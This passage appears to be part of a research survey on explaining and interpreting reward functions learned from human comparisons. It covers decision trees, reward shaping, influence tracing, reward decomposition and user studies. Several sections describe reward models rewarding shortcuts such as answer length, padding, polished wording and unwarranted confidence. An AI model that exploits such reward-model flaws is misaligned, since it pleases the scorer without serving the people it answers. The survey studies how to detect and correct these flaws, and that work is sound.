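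Training one utility on four tasks helped, because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two. Its accuracy with the colours swapped was 53 to 87 per cent. Hwang and colleagues then added a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the utility to base its preference on the part of its internal representation that matched the reason. This raised accuracy to 96 to 100 per cent. A program supplied both the preferences and the reasons, and people's reasons may be less reliable. The reasons also did not make the utility readable, because it is still a neural network.

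Language has no obvious list of measurements either, and utilities fitted to preferences between texts can pick up similar shortcuts, such as the length and style of an answer (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, 2026). *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a test where a model had to pick the odd one out from five foods. If the training examples always contained four fruits and something else, the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" worked perfectly. On other categories, models trained only on such preferences often did no better than chance, probably because they had learned that rule. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) makes such a utility more readable by having it first score an answer on named qualities like helpfulness and correctness. The readability comes from extra labels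 for those qualities, which people must provide as well as their preferences.

### Simplifying a utility before showing it

If the utility already exists as a network, a designer can look for a simpler one that leads to the same behaviour. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use the potential shaping described earlier, which adds the change in a number $\Phi(s)$ to the reward without affecting the best policy. They search for the $\Phi$ that makes the adjusted reward as simple as possible. One of their measures favours rewards with a small average size, which tends to leave most steps at or near zero. Another favours rewards that change little from one step to the next.

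Suppose the robot in the room earns 10 for docking, 1 for every metre it moves towards the dock and −1 for every metre it moves away. Without discounting, setting $\Phi$ to the distance from the dock cancels the rewards for movement. The reader then has only the 10 for docking to look at, instead of a different number for every movement.

Jenner and Gleave first tried this in a ten-by-ten grid, using hand-written rewards that they had obscured with several kinds of shaping. Their method recovered something close to the original reward each time. It helped much less with rewards learned from simulated preferences, which remained noisy and hard to understand, although the goal was often somewhat easier to see. In a second problem, driving a car out of a valley, the learned rewards became clearly simpler but were still noisy.

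Jenner and Gleave argue that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward. If so, the display is accurate, and any confusion it causes is evidence of flaws in the utility. However, the simplified reward can mislead. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so an agent trained on the original utility may behave differently from one trained on the version people see.

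### Would the same tools explain a hand-written reward?

Most of these tools work on any reward. The simplification method only needs to calculate the reward for each step, and a saliency map can show how much each input affects the output of a hand-written formula or a network. Researchers have in effect already applied trees to hand-written rewards, because the simulated teachers in these experiments used such rewards to judge trajectories, so all the aircraft trees are readable approximations of formulas the researchers had written themselves.

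A hand-written reward often needs no such help. The true reward in the chase task was

$$R = -\big(\,|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{aiming error} + 5 \times |\text{roll}| + 100 \times [\text{altitude} < 50]\,\big),$$

where the last term applies only below the altitude limit. This is shorter than a tree with 17 regions, and it includes the ideal distance that the tree missed. But Bewley and colleagues spent several hours developing the rewards for the three tasks, and other choices would have been equally reasonable. The formula is easy to read, but a designer who can't write a good one in the first place has to get the utility some other way.

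Some hand-written rewards are also hard to read. In the spacecraft task, the reward depends on whether the physics simulator counts a touchdown as a landing or a crash, and the code does not document the criteria. The tree's rule to stay below a speed of 0.55 is much clearer. Language models can now write rewards as short programs. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, describes these programs as relatively easy to interpret and modify, but warns that they can still be wrong if the available variables leave out something important. Trees have the same limitation because they can test only the measurements they receive.

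*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) divides the work between a designer and a teacher. The designer lists the objectives of a task and keeps asking why each one matters. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both come down to saving time, which the designer can measure as the trip's duration. An algorithm then removes redundant measurements, using a diagram of which ones cause which. Finally, the teacher compares hypothetical outcomes to set the weights. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, so a single wrong answer could rule out the correct weights. The result should be easy to read because the designer chose a weighted sum of familiar quantities before the teacher made any comparisons.

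Comparisons do add a record of where the rewards came from. Someone who questions the low reward for flying below the altitude limit can look up the 49 comparisons behind it, but the −100 in the formula has only the designer's judgement behind it, unless the designer wrote down a reason. The record shows only which answers led to a reward, though, and people may have been judging something else when they gave those answers. In the driving task, tracing the reward for facing away from the goal would lead to comparisons in which people had sensibly preferred the cars that reached the goal.

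## Explaining single decisions from comparisons and stated reasons

If someone asks why a robot that learned from comparisons turned left at the table, its designer can point to people's choices between behaviours that anyone can watch again. This is the best argument that preferences make single decisions easier to justify, but the designer first has to find the choices that led to that turn.

### Tracing a decision to comparisons

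With a tree-shaped utility, the designer can look up the comparisons behind each region's reward. This isn't possible with a neural network, because every comparison affects many weights. The designer could test a comparison's effect directly by removing it, retraining the utility and the policy, and seeing whether the robot still turns left, but repeating this for 700 comparisons would take far too long.

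A cheaper method estimates how much one training step on a comparison changes the utility of turning left relative to turning right. For a utility that is a weighted sum of features $\psi$, fitted with the logistic loss, the change is

$$\eta\,(1-p)\,\big(\psi^{+}-\psi^{-}\big)\cdot\big(\psi_{\text{left}}-\psi_{\text{right}}\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, $p$ is the probability the model already gave to the teacher's answer, and $\psi^{+}$ and $\psi^{-}$ are the features of the preferred and rejected paths. Suppose that turning left saves 2 seconds near the person and adds 3 seconds of travel. With the earlier weights of −0.5 and −0.2 and a step size of 0.01, the three answers about path A have these effects:

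| Teacher's answer | $p$ | Effect on left relative to right |
|---|---|---|
| 14-second detour over path A | 0.77 | +0.05 |
| 19-second detour over path A | 0.55 | +0.16 |
| Path A over 21-second detour | 0.55 | −0.18 |

The designer could then tell the person that two answers favoured the turn and one counted against it, and which paths the teacher was comparing each time.

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies a related technique to utilities fitted to preferences. It estimates how much each comparison contributes to the utility's errors on a small set of trusted comparisons. If experts provide the trusted set, the estimates show which of the other answers fit the experts' strategies. Even these estimates take a lot of computation for large models. To work with limited computing resources, *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025)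 uses only about 8,500 comparisons of very short summaries and leaves out the original texts.

*TREX* (2026) makes retraining practical by removing whole groups of similar trajectories instead of single examples. It trains a new policy without each group in turn to see how that group shaped the agent's behaviour. In this paper, "preference" means the weight a user gives to each of several objectives, and nobody compares trajectories. Tracing behaviour to training data therefore doesn't require comparisons, but comparisons make it possible to trace it back to a person's judgement.

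### What a trace leaves out

A trace shows which judgements influenced a decision, but not the reasons for those judgements. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of a self-driving car trained on recordings in which the driver always stops for a person crossing with dogs. At least four rewards fit these recordings, so the car could learn to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag.

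Tracing the car's decision to stop could lead to the same recordings whichever of these it has learned. "It stopped because people preferred trajectories in which it stopped" is true in all four cases, but we can't predict from it what the car will do when it meets a dog on its own.

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the decision. "The car stopped to protect the dogs" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the car has learned to stop only for people.

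How much people like an explanation can be a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,819 people made 18,891 choices between explanations about whether a person or an AI had written a text. When an AI had written the text and the two explanations pointed to different authors, people preferred the one that pointed to the AI only 50.8 per cent of the time. The study did not measure whether explanations were faithful to a model, but this result is a good reason to test faithfulness without relying on what people find convincing.

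### Finding the moments that mattered

A comparison of two 60-step clips does not show which of the 120 states decided it. An algorithm can try to work this out by learning a weight for each state along with the utility. One network turns each state $s$ into a list of numbers $e(s)$, and another gives the state a weight $w(s)$. The return of a trajectory is then

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} w(s)\,\theta^\top e(s),$$

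where $\theta$ is a further list of numbers that training fits to the comparisons. One penalty pushes most weights towards zero, on the assumption that only a few states matter. Another discourages sudden changes between neighbouring states, because an important event usually lasts several steps. The states with the largest weights, positive or negative, serve as the explanation.

This method's developers tried it on the Atari game Beam Rider and examined the highest-weighted state in each of 60 clips. They judged about three quarters of these states to be critical, such as those in which the player's ship was destroyed. In the rest, the ship was flying or firing in open space, or the screen was flickering. The screen also flickers when a ship is destroyed, which may explain why the method gave flickering states so much weight.

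They also devised a test that didn't depend on their own judgement. They took expert recordings of four simulated robots, removed the steps with the largest weights, and trained new agents to imitate what was left. For three of the robots, removing 10 per cent of the steps in this way significantly lowered the new agents' performance, while removing 40 per cent at random did not lower it.

The test shows that the weights pick out states that matter for the task, but this doesn't quite show what the utility relies on, because a state's reward is its weight multiplied by a score, $\theta^\top e(s)$. A state with a weight of 0.1 and a score of 20 therefore adds more to the return than one with a weight of 1 and a score of 0.5. The preferences were also simulated from the tasks' own rewards, so the weights don't show which moments influence people.

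Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, has the teacher provide this information. After choosing a clip, the teacher marks the steps in both clips that mattered to the choice. From a saliency map of the utility, the algorithm calculates a score for each step. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + 0.25\,L_{\text{marks}} + 0.23\,L_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss for the comparisons. The second is low when the marked steps have high saliency and the others have low saliency, and the third penalises high saliency overall. Together, they train the utility to predict the teacher's choice and to respond most to the steps the teacher marked.

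Karalus added this to PEBBLE, the method that recalculates old rewards, and trained three simulated robots with 700 comparisons each. Over ten runs, the average result during training was better with the marks for all three robots, but the difference was clear only for the one-legged hopper. The robots eventually reached the same performance with or without the marks. The marks also helped with several of the error-prone simulated teachers from Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

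A program, not a person, chose between clips and marked the steps. It chose using the simulator's reward, but marked steps using a saliency tool applied to a policy that had already learned the task. The marks therefore showed which steps mattered to that policy, which may not be the steps that decided the preference. Karalus measured how quickly the robots learned, but did not test whether the utility's saliency scores matched a teacher's marks on new clips.

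### Asking teachers for their reasons

A marked step shows when something important happened but not what it was. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) let the teacher tick reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness" from a list. Their network outputs a reward for each step and a probability for each reason. Training fits the rewards to the preferences and the probabilities to the ticked reasons.

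They collected 350 answers about a simulated off-road robot and added the fitted utility to a hand-written reward. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 77.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 67.5 per cent for a robot trained on the hand-written reward alone. These results can't show how much the reasons contributed, because the second robot had no human feedback.

A predicted reason also need not be faithful to the reward. The network calculates the reward and the reasons from the same internal layer, but it can use different information from that layer for each. It could correctly predict that a teacher would tick "safe clearance" while rewarding the robot mainly for a short path. Hwang and colleagues' method for the coloured cubes is stricter because it ties the preference itself to the stated reason.

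In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) deal with reasons before the teacher answers. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, which usually teach some features better than others. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may consistently avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. An earlier method identifies which features were taught well, which were taught poorly and which are irrelevant.

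The algorithm keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the poorly taught ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. As a result, the most informative queries compare paths that differ in a poorly taught feature. With each query, the robot gives the teacher a message that names the feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it.

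The preference model has to allow for this instruction. If $a_i$ is the attention that the teacher pays to feature $i$, the chance of preferring path B to path A is

$$\Pr(B \succ A) = \operatorname{logistic}\Big(\sum_i a_i\,\theta_i\,\big[\psi_i(B)-\psi_i(A)\big]\Big).$$

For the two paths across the room, a teacher who attends fully to both features prefers B with probability 0.77. If the teacher ignores travel time and considers only closeness to the person, the probability rises to 0.88. An algorithm that misjudged how much the teacher attends to each feature would fit the wrong weights.

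In simulations without the message, the new starting assumptions improved results by 13.0 per cent on average after five queries, and by 30.8 per cent in the best case. Merker and colleagues then tested both ideas on 12 people, who each answered ten queries in each of two coffee-carrying tasks under every condition. The starting assumptions and the message each significantly improved the fitted utility, and using both worked best. With the message, people found the queries easier to answer and understood their purpose better. Their reported workload fell from about 25 to about 17 out of 100.

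The participants had been told the goals of the task, and the message always named the right feature. Outside the experiment, the algorithm may misjudge which feature needs attention. With the message, participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not clearly prefer the versions that included it. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. In the simulations, when only one feature was poorly taught, answers based only on that feature helped at first, but further answers of that kind made the results worse because they held no information about how to balance it against the others.

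The message explains a query, not a decision by the robot, and it is faithful in that it names a feature whose weight the algorithm has just reset. It could also improve later explanations, since "You preferred this path when we asked you to judge its distance from the laptop" is closer to a reason than "you preferred this path". But the instruction may have influenced the answer, as the displayed numbers did in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

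### Checking the reasons in a fitted utility

Teachers can also judge explanations of a reward after it has been fitted. In the method by Mahmud and colleagues, a tester picks a state from the recordings, such as the car meeting a person with dogs. The algorithm shows the reward for that state and a score for how much each feature influences it. If the dogs alone have almost no influence, the tester can reject the explanation. The algorithm then draws another reward that fits the recordings and shows its explanation, and the tester picks the better explanation. The algorithm refits the reward to agree with this choice, and the process repeats until the tester approves every explanation.

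In this way the tester can find a fault that would appear only when a dog crosses alone, even though no recording shows this. But the tester has to recognise a correct explanation, which is harder than recognising good driving.

How well this works depends on the kind of explanation. The *gradient* shows how much the reward would rise or fall if each feature increased slightly. When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient is the list of weights, so a tester who gives the correct gradient reveals the whole reward. Choosing between two gradients gives less information. In an idealised case with random explanations, each choice halves the set of possible rewards, and seven choices remove 99 per cent of it.

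The kind of saliency map that Mahmud and colleagues tested shows only the size of each effect. For the robot in the room, it would give 0.5 for closeness and 0.2 for travel time. A reward that encouraged the robot to crowd people would produce the same map.

Mahmud and colleagues tried the method on five small simulated problems in which features that always occurred together in training no longer did in testing. The table shows the agent's average cost in two of these problems when the tester chose between two explanations at a time.

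| What the reward was learned from | Stopping for people and dogs | Avoiding lava |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked trajectories only | 4.19 | 7.72 |
| Ranked trajectories and gradients | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Ranked trajectories and saliency maps | 15.6 | 5.50 |
| True reward | 2.00 | 2.50 |

In the dog problem, saliency maps led to a much worse result than no explanations. They showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car should stop for them. The maps were accurate about what they showed, so an explanation can be faithful but too incomplete to rely on safely.

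Trying the corrected reward in new situations is a demanding test of that reward, but it tests the explanations only indirectly. The study did not test whether people can judge feature scores reliably. The method also doesn't depend on comparisons of behaviour, since a tester could examine a hand-written reward in the same way.

### Comparing two agents

Someone who asks why a robot turned left may want to know why it didn't turn right. An answer to such a question is called a *contrastive explanation*. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) generate these explanations by comparing two trained agents.

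Their method runs the first agent and stops wherever the second would have acted differently. From that state, it follows each agent for up to ten steps and records where each ends up. Many of these disagreements arise only because one agent is less competent, so the method keeps a disagreement only if it meets three conditions:

- Both agents are confident in their choices.
- They give the starting state similar values.
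- They give similar values to the states they each reach.

It then tests statistically which features differ between the two agents' end states, and fills in a sentence listing the differences.

The researchers tested this on simulated cars merging into a lane occupied by another vehicle. A cautious car slowed down and merged behind it. The others were trained on the same reward but with more weight on progress, at four levels. At the lowest level, the car also merged behind, and the method kept none of its 1,490 disagreements with the cautious car. At the three higher levels, the cars merged in front, and the method kept 182, 216 and 927 disagreements. It kept none between pairs of cars trained on the same reward, or between a well-trained car and a barely trained one.

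These controls are a reasonable check that the method detects differences in strategy rather than skill. But the resulting explanation is a list of raw measurements, in which one car prefers smaller values of two coordinates, heading and speed, and a larger steering angle. A passenger would probably learn more from "it prefers to merge behind". The explanation also describes a car's general tendencies, although the stored disagreements could show what each car would have done at a particular moment.

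The "preferences" in the study's title are weights in a hand-written reward. No one compared examples of driving, so the study is evidence that contrastive explanations are possible without preference-based learning.

### Testing a reason by editing an answer

A language model's answer can be edited, which allows a more direct test of a proposed reason. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use this to explain why a reward model gives one answer a higher score than another. The method has four steps:

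1. A second language model, the explainer, reads the prompt and both answers, and proposes reasons such as "answers the question directly before adding context".
2. An editing program adds that quality to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both edited answers. The reason passes if the first score rises and the second falls.
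4. The explainer trains on the results through direct preference optimisation, with the reasons that passed as the preferred examples.

One of their examples is the question of why cattle can fly. The weaker answer described cattle at length before getting to the point. When the program added an opening sentence stating that cattle cannot fly, the answer's score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. Removing the direct opening from the better answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. After the edit, the weaker answer still contained a muddled remark about cattle having wings, so its large rise came from directness rather than from correcting that error.

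He and colleagues tested three reasons for each of 300 new pairs of answers. The table shows the percentage of reasons that passed in both directions. GPT-4o proposed reasons without such training, and the older method chose from a fixed list of qualities.

| Reward model | Older method | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Skywork | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
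| RM-Mistral | 19.2% | 38.1% | 45.3% |

Even the best version failed the editing test more than half the time. In a separate test, a language model read a reason and picked the answer that fitted it better. With reasons from the best version for FsfairX, it picked the higher-scoring answer 91.6 per cent of the time. Many reasons therefore described a real difference between the answers but failed the editing test, so they were plausible but not shown to be faithful.

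A reason may fail this test only because the edit was poor, or pass only because the edit also changed something else. In another example, the reason was that the better answer invites the user to specify which kind of wave they mean. The program added this invitation to the weaker answer in place of an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. The score rose by about 2.5 points, but some of that may have come from removing the irrelevant question. Two language models rated the quality of the edits above 9 out of 10 on average, though one of them had also made the edits.

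The explainer also helped reveal faults in the reward models. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral, He and colleagues identified six qualities that might raise a score without improving an answer, including padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's details and unwarranted confidence. They added these qualities to rejected answers and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2, so the explanations accounted for only part of the improvement.

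All of this explains the reward model's scores, and not necessarily the answers of a language model trained on them.

### Showing explanations to the teacher

Explanations might also help teachers give better feedback during training. *Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026) presents free software for studying this. The software fits a utility to comparisons of short clips, trains an agent on it, and can add explanations to the clips before the teacher chooses. It works with more than 200 simulated environments and includes a website for collecting answers from large groups.

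Three explanation tools come with it. *Integrated Gradients* measures how much each input contributes to an output as the inputs change from a reference case to the actual one. *Kernel SHAP* estimates each input's contribution by testing many combinations with some inputs left out. *TracInCP* uses versions of the network saved during training to estimate how much each training example influenced a result. This is much like the calculation for the left turn.

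For the two paths across the room, Integrated Gradients could take path B as the reference and explain why path A has a lower utility. The extra time near the person contributes −2, and the shorter journey contributes +0.8. These sum to −1.2, the difference between the utilities. This is a useful check, because if the contributions don't add up to the difference, the explanation must have left something out. But the contributions depend on the reference. If the reference has no travel time and no time near the person, closeness and travel time contribute −2 each.

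Chouliaras and colleagues trained agents on three Atari games with simulated teachers. The agents generally did as well as agents trained on the game's own score, and sometimes better. The explanation tools lengthened the experiments but otherwise made no difference, as expected, since the simulated teachers chose clips by their true rewards and did not need explanations. The website handled 1,000 users at once, but these were also programs following a script. The study therefore shows that the software works, but not that its explanations are faithful or help anyone choose. Chouliaras and colleagues think the reward model needs explaining in more detail.

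## Testing whether people understand the agent better

Software can display an explanation correctly without helping anyone understand the agent. Researchers measure understanding either by asking people how well they understand the agent or by giving them a task that requires understanding, such as predicting its next move. The two measures often disagree. The study that comes closest to testing whether preferences make an agent easier to understand only asked people how well they understood it.

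### A robot that follows its user's wishes while it learns

In that study, Angelopoulos and colleagues had 26 people watch a robot learn to reach a goal on a grid. The participants placed the goal and the obstacles, then chose which of the four navigation styles they wanted the robot to use: passing obstacles clockwise or anti-clockwise, or keeping to the north or south of the map.

The robot used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state and corrects it after every step. A supervising program, called a shield, checked each action before the robot carried it out. If the action was unsafe, the shield replaced it with a random safe one. It then looked up the action that best fitted the participant's wish, and substituted that action if it was safe and

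$$Q(s, a_{\text{preferred}}) \geq Q(s, a_{\text{chosen}}).$$

Suppose the robot in the room tries to step right, which has an estimate of −6, and its user prefers left, which has an estimate of −4. The shield makes it step left because that estimate is higher. If the robot had chosen to go straight, with an estimate of −3, the shield would not have intervened. Once the robot always picks the action with the highest estimate, the user's preference can only break ties, so it matters mostly while the robot is still experimenting.

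When the shield changed an action, the robot could explain why in one sentence, by saying what would have happened otherwise. Each participant saw the robot learn in four ways, with and without the wish and with and without explanations. They rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood why the robot moved as it did (legibility, $L$), how well they understood what it would do next (predictability, $P$) and how far it behaved as expected (expectability, $E$). The researchers combined the ratings into a transparency score:

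$$T = 0.385L + 0.352P + 0.299E.$$

The table compares the conditions on this score. A small p-value means a difference this large would be unlikely if the two conditions were equivalent.

| Higher score | Lower score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Wish and explanations | Neither | .002 |
| Wish and explanations | Explanations only | below .001 |
| Wish and explanations | Wish only | .036 |
| Wish only | Explanations only | .030 |

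The researchers reported no significant difference between following the wish and doing neither, which is the comparison that matters most for the claim about preferences. Explanations alone did not help either. Comparing four conditions in pairs takes six tests, and a strict correction for that many would require a p-value below about .008. Only the first two results in the table would pass.

Participants stated a wish in every condition, even when the robot was going to ignore it. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that a robot that explained itself while ignoring the wish may have made people feel disregarded. If so, following the wish did better partly because it avoided that feeling. A group that had never stated a wish would have been a better control.

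The wish also changed how well the robot learned. Going north or clockwise helped it collect reward faster, and going south or anti-clockwise slowed it down. People may find a competent robot easier to understand, so the ratings could partly reflect its performance.

The journal version, *What is behind the curtain* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2025), also describes 26 participants and has the same main findings. It probably reports the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a replication.

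The study is reasonable evidence that people find a robot more transparent when it both does what they asked and explains itself. It is much weaker evidence for learning from comparisons, since the robot still learned from a numerical reward. A participant who asked for clockwise turns could also state the robot's rule before it moved, whereas a teacher who has compared 700 pairs of clips may have no such rule in mind. Participants also rated how predictable the robot was, but they were not asked to predict what it would do.

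### Showing people the parts of a numerical reward

Other researchers have tested whether people understand an agent better when they can see what its reward consists of. The agent learns a separate estimate for each part $c$ of the reward and chooses actions by the sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

This is called *reward decomposition*. With the original hand-written reward, which included a penalty of 50 for touching the person, the robot's estimates at the table might be as follows.

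| Action | Docking | Travel time | Touching the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +10 | −12 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Right | +10 | −9 | −5 | −4 |

The robot goes left because it is penalised less for taking three extra seconds than for raising the risk of touching the person from 1 to 10 per cent. In experiments, people usually see these numbers as coloured bars.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested the bars on 127 people with simulated driving agents and on 159 others with agents that played Pacman. Participants had to work out each agent's priorities, such as whether it prioritised speed or changing lanes. Some saw bars beside still images, and others saw short videos without bars. The study also varied the scenes, which were either typical moments or ones in which the choice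 of action mattered a lot.

The bars significantly improved people's answers in both experiments. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, which made its priorities fairly hard to tell apart. Among people who saw important moments, 55 per cent of answers were correct with bars and 26 per cent without. Among those who saw typical moments, the figures were 44 and 18 per cent. But in the driving experiment, people who saw bars were no more confident or satisfied than those who didn't.

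The Pacman agents also show that reading an agent's rewards isn't enough to know what it will do. An ordinary pill earned 1 point, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20, yet an agent trained on these rewards concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them. The bars make this visible by showing the agent's expected total reward from each source.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited their task too well. The questions were about the agent's priorities, which the bars display almost directly.

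*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) used a harder test. The researchers showed 124 people with no training in AI an agent playing a simple war game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four areas the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

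People who saw the bars wrote significantly better descriptions than those who did not. Eight of them noticed a flaw that nobody else mentioned. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging its allies even when it attacked enemies, because it had learned its estimates while still acting partly at random.

People's predictions of the agent's decisions were much less encouraging. No group got better at predicting over the session. In three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both kinds of explanation predicted worst and people who saw neither predicted best. Some of those who saw both tried to take everything into account and complained that it was confusing. In another decision, everyone who saw only the bars predicted wrongly. The agent's own health was crucial to that decision, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the saliency maps to see this. People can therefore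 give a better account of how an agent works without being better at predicting what it will do.

Another method shows people what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) had a driving agent take its second-best action and then continue normally for seven steps. They showed the result next to what the agent actually did. In two studies, participants who saw both these alternatives and the reward bars ranked the agent's priorities more accurately than those who saw only one.

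All the agents in these experiments maximised numbers that a designer had written, so numerical rewards can be explained well enough to improve people's understanding. The benefit depended on the designer dividing the reward into parts with familiar names. Researchers could draw the same bars for a utility fitted to comparisons if it were a sum of named features, but if the utility were a single neural network, there would be only one bar.

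### Training an agent to do what people expect

A designer can also train the agent to behave less surprisingly in the first place. Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search* (2022), do this with comparisons. Their teacher sees two segments and picks the one that is more *expected*, which may not be the better one. With the Bradley–Terry model, the algorithm fits a function $u$ that gives high values to expected behaviour. The agent then maximises

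$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda \big[ u(s_t,a_t) + H_{\text{world}} + H_{\text{policy}} \big] \Big)\right].$$

Here $r$ is a written reward, and $\lambda$ determines how much reward the agent will give up to meet expectations. The two $H$ terms measure how random the world's responses and the agent's choices are. They are included so that the agent matches the whole range of behaviour people expect, with roughly the expected frequencies. Without them, the agent could do best by repeating the single most expected trajectory.

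The method is meant for observers who are wrong about how the world works. In one simulation, the observer believed the robot would slip on ice and cope easily with sand. The robot took the sandy route the observer expected when sand only slowed it down, but took the other route when it was likely to get stuck in the sand.

Gong and Zhang also tested the method on simulated driving in sleet, where the car in front suddenly slows down. Of the 14 people who supplied the comparisons, 12 expected braking to work well, although the road was slippery. The researchers trained three agents and asked 11 other people to rate the agents' behaviour from 1 to 10.

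| Trained on | Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward and comparisons | Braked, then changed lanes | 7.6 |
| Comparisons only | Braked and came dangerously close | 5.9 |
| Written reward only | Changed lanes at once | 5.0 |

The ratings differed significantly overall (p = .037). This experiment did compare an agent trained only on comparisons with one trained only on a written reward. However, the gap between those two agents is small given that there were only 11 raters, the agents did not drive equally safely, and the ratings measured how much people liked the behaviour. The comparisons were also about what people expected, so the result provides little evidence about ordinary preferences.

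An agent that behaves as people expect can even leave them with a worse understanding of it. Someone who watches the car brake first may conclude that braking works in sleet, when the car braked partly because people believe it works. They would then be unprepared when the car has to ignore their expectations. Gong and Zhang note that users may find it hard to understand why the agent sometimes overrides their preferences, and suggest that a practical system should explain this.

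### Noticing when feedback has made an agent worse

People who have trained an agent may also overestimate how well it learned what they meant. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied 280 people who gave feedback to an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid containing lava. Participants corrected the actions they disagreed with. The researchers had trained a small set of policies beforehand, and the system chose the one that agreed best with the corrections so far.

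After each of the five updates, one group was only told about the new policy, which took effect automatically. The other three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups saw the policies on the board where they had given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The researchers had warned participants that updates could make the agent worse. In the group without a choice, 65 per cent of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards. Participants who saw the policies on the feedback board recognised 42.0 per cent of the harmful updates, while those who saw them on the board with the largest difference recognised 72.7 per cent.

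Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. Another possible reason is that participants judged updates by the feedback board, the only one they were shown. In the group without a choice, updates improved the score on that board in 74 per cent of cases, more often than they improved the average. Some participants who kept a harmful update had therefore probably seen it do better on that board and wrongly assumed that it would do better elsewhere too.

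Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, even though one demonstration was less informative. People who saw the feedback board gave higher ratings for how well they could see the effect of their feedback.

This is a problem for any study that asks teachers how well they understand an agent they have trained. A teacher who has answered hundreds of queries may assume that the robot has learned what they want, and rate it highly for transparency. Corrections differ from comparisons, so the effect may be larger or smaller in preference-based learning. The most helpful demonstration would also be harder to produce there, because the researchers found the most revealing board by using the true score, which is unavailable when the goal is known only through comparisons. A designer could instead look for situations in which the old and new policies act most differently.

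### Explanations people prefer and explanations that help

If people's ratings are unreliable, training a model on their preferences may not make its explanations more useful. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* tests this with the text-detection task described earlier. A language model produced hints about what to look for in a text, without saying whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers trained one version of the model on the collected choices between explanations, using a Bradley–Terry reward model.

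They trained another version of the language model to help people decide correctly. They collected 21,263 decisions from people who had seen a text with an explanation, and trained a program to predict such decisions. The language model earned more reward when the program predicted a higher chance of a correct decision. A third version earned reward when the model itself identified the author correctly.

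In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers.

| What people saw | All texts | Written by a person | Written by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Explanations from the untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| Explanations trained on people's preferences | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Explanations trained on the model's own accuracy | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
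| Explanations trained on people's decisions | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

Training on preferences produced explanations that people preferred, as intended. In a separate test, people chose them over unoptimised ones 62.2 per cent of the time. But people were almost 10 percentage points less accurate with these explanations than with ones trained on decisions, and no better at recognising AI-written texts than people who saw no explanation. One reason may be that the preferences partly reflected length. When one explanation was more than 50 words longer than the other, people chose it 58.7 per cent of the time.

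Being good at the task didn't make the model good at explaining it either. The version trained on its own accuracy identified the author correctly 85.6 per cent of the time, but people who read its explanations did so only 54.7 per cent of the time.

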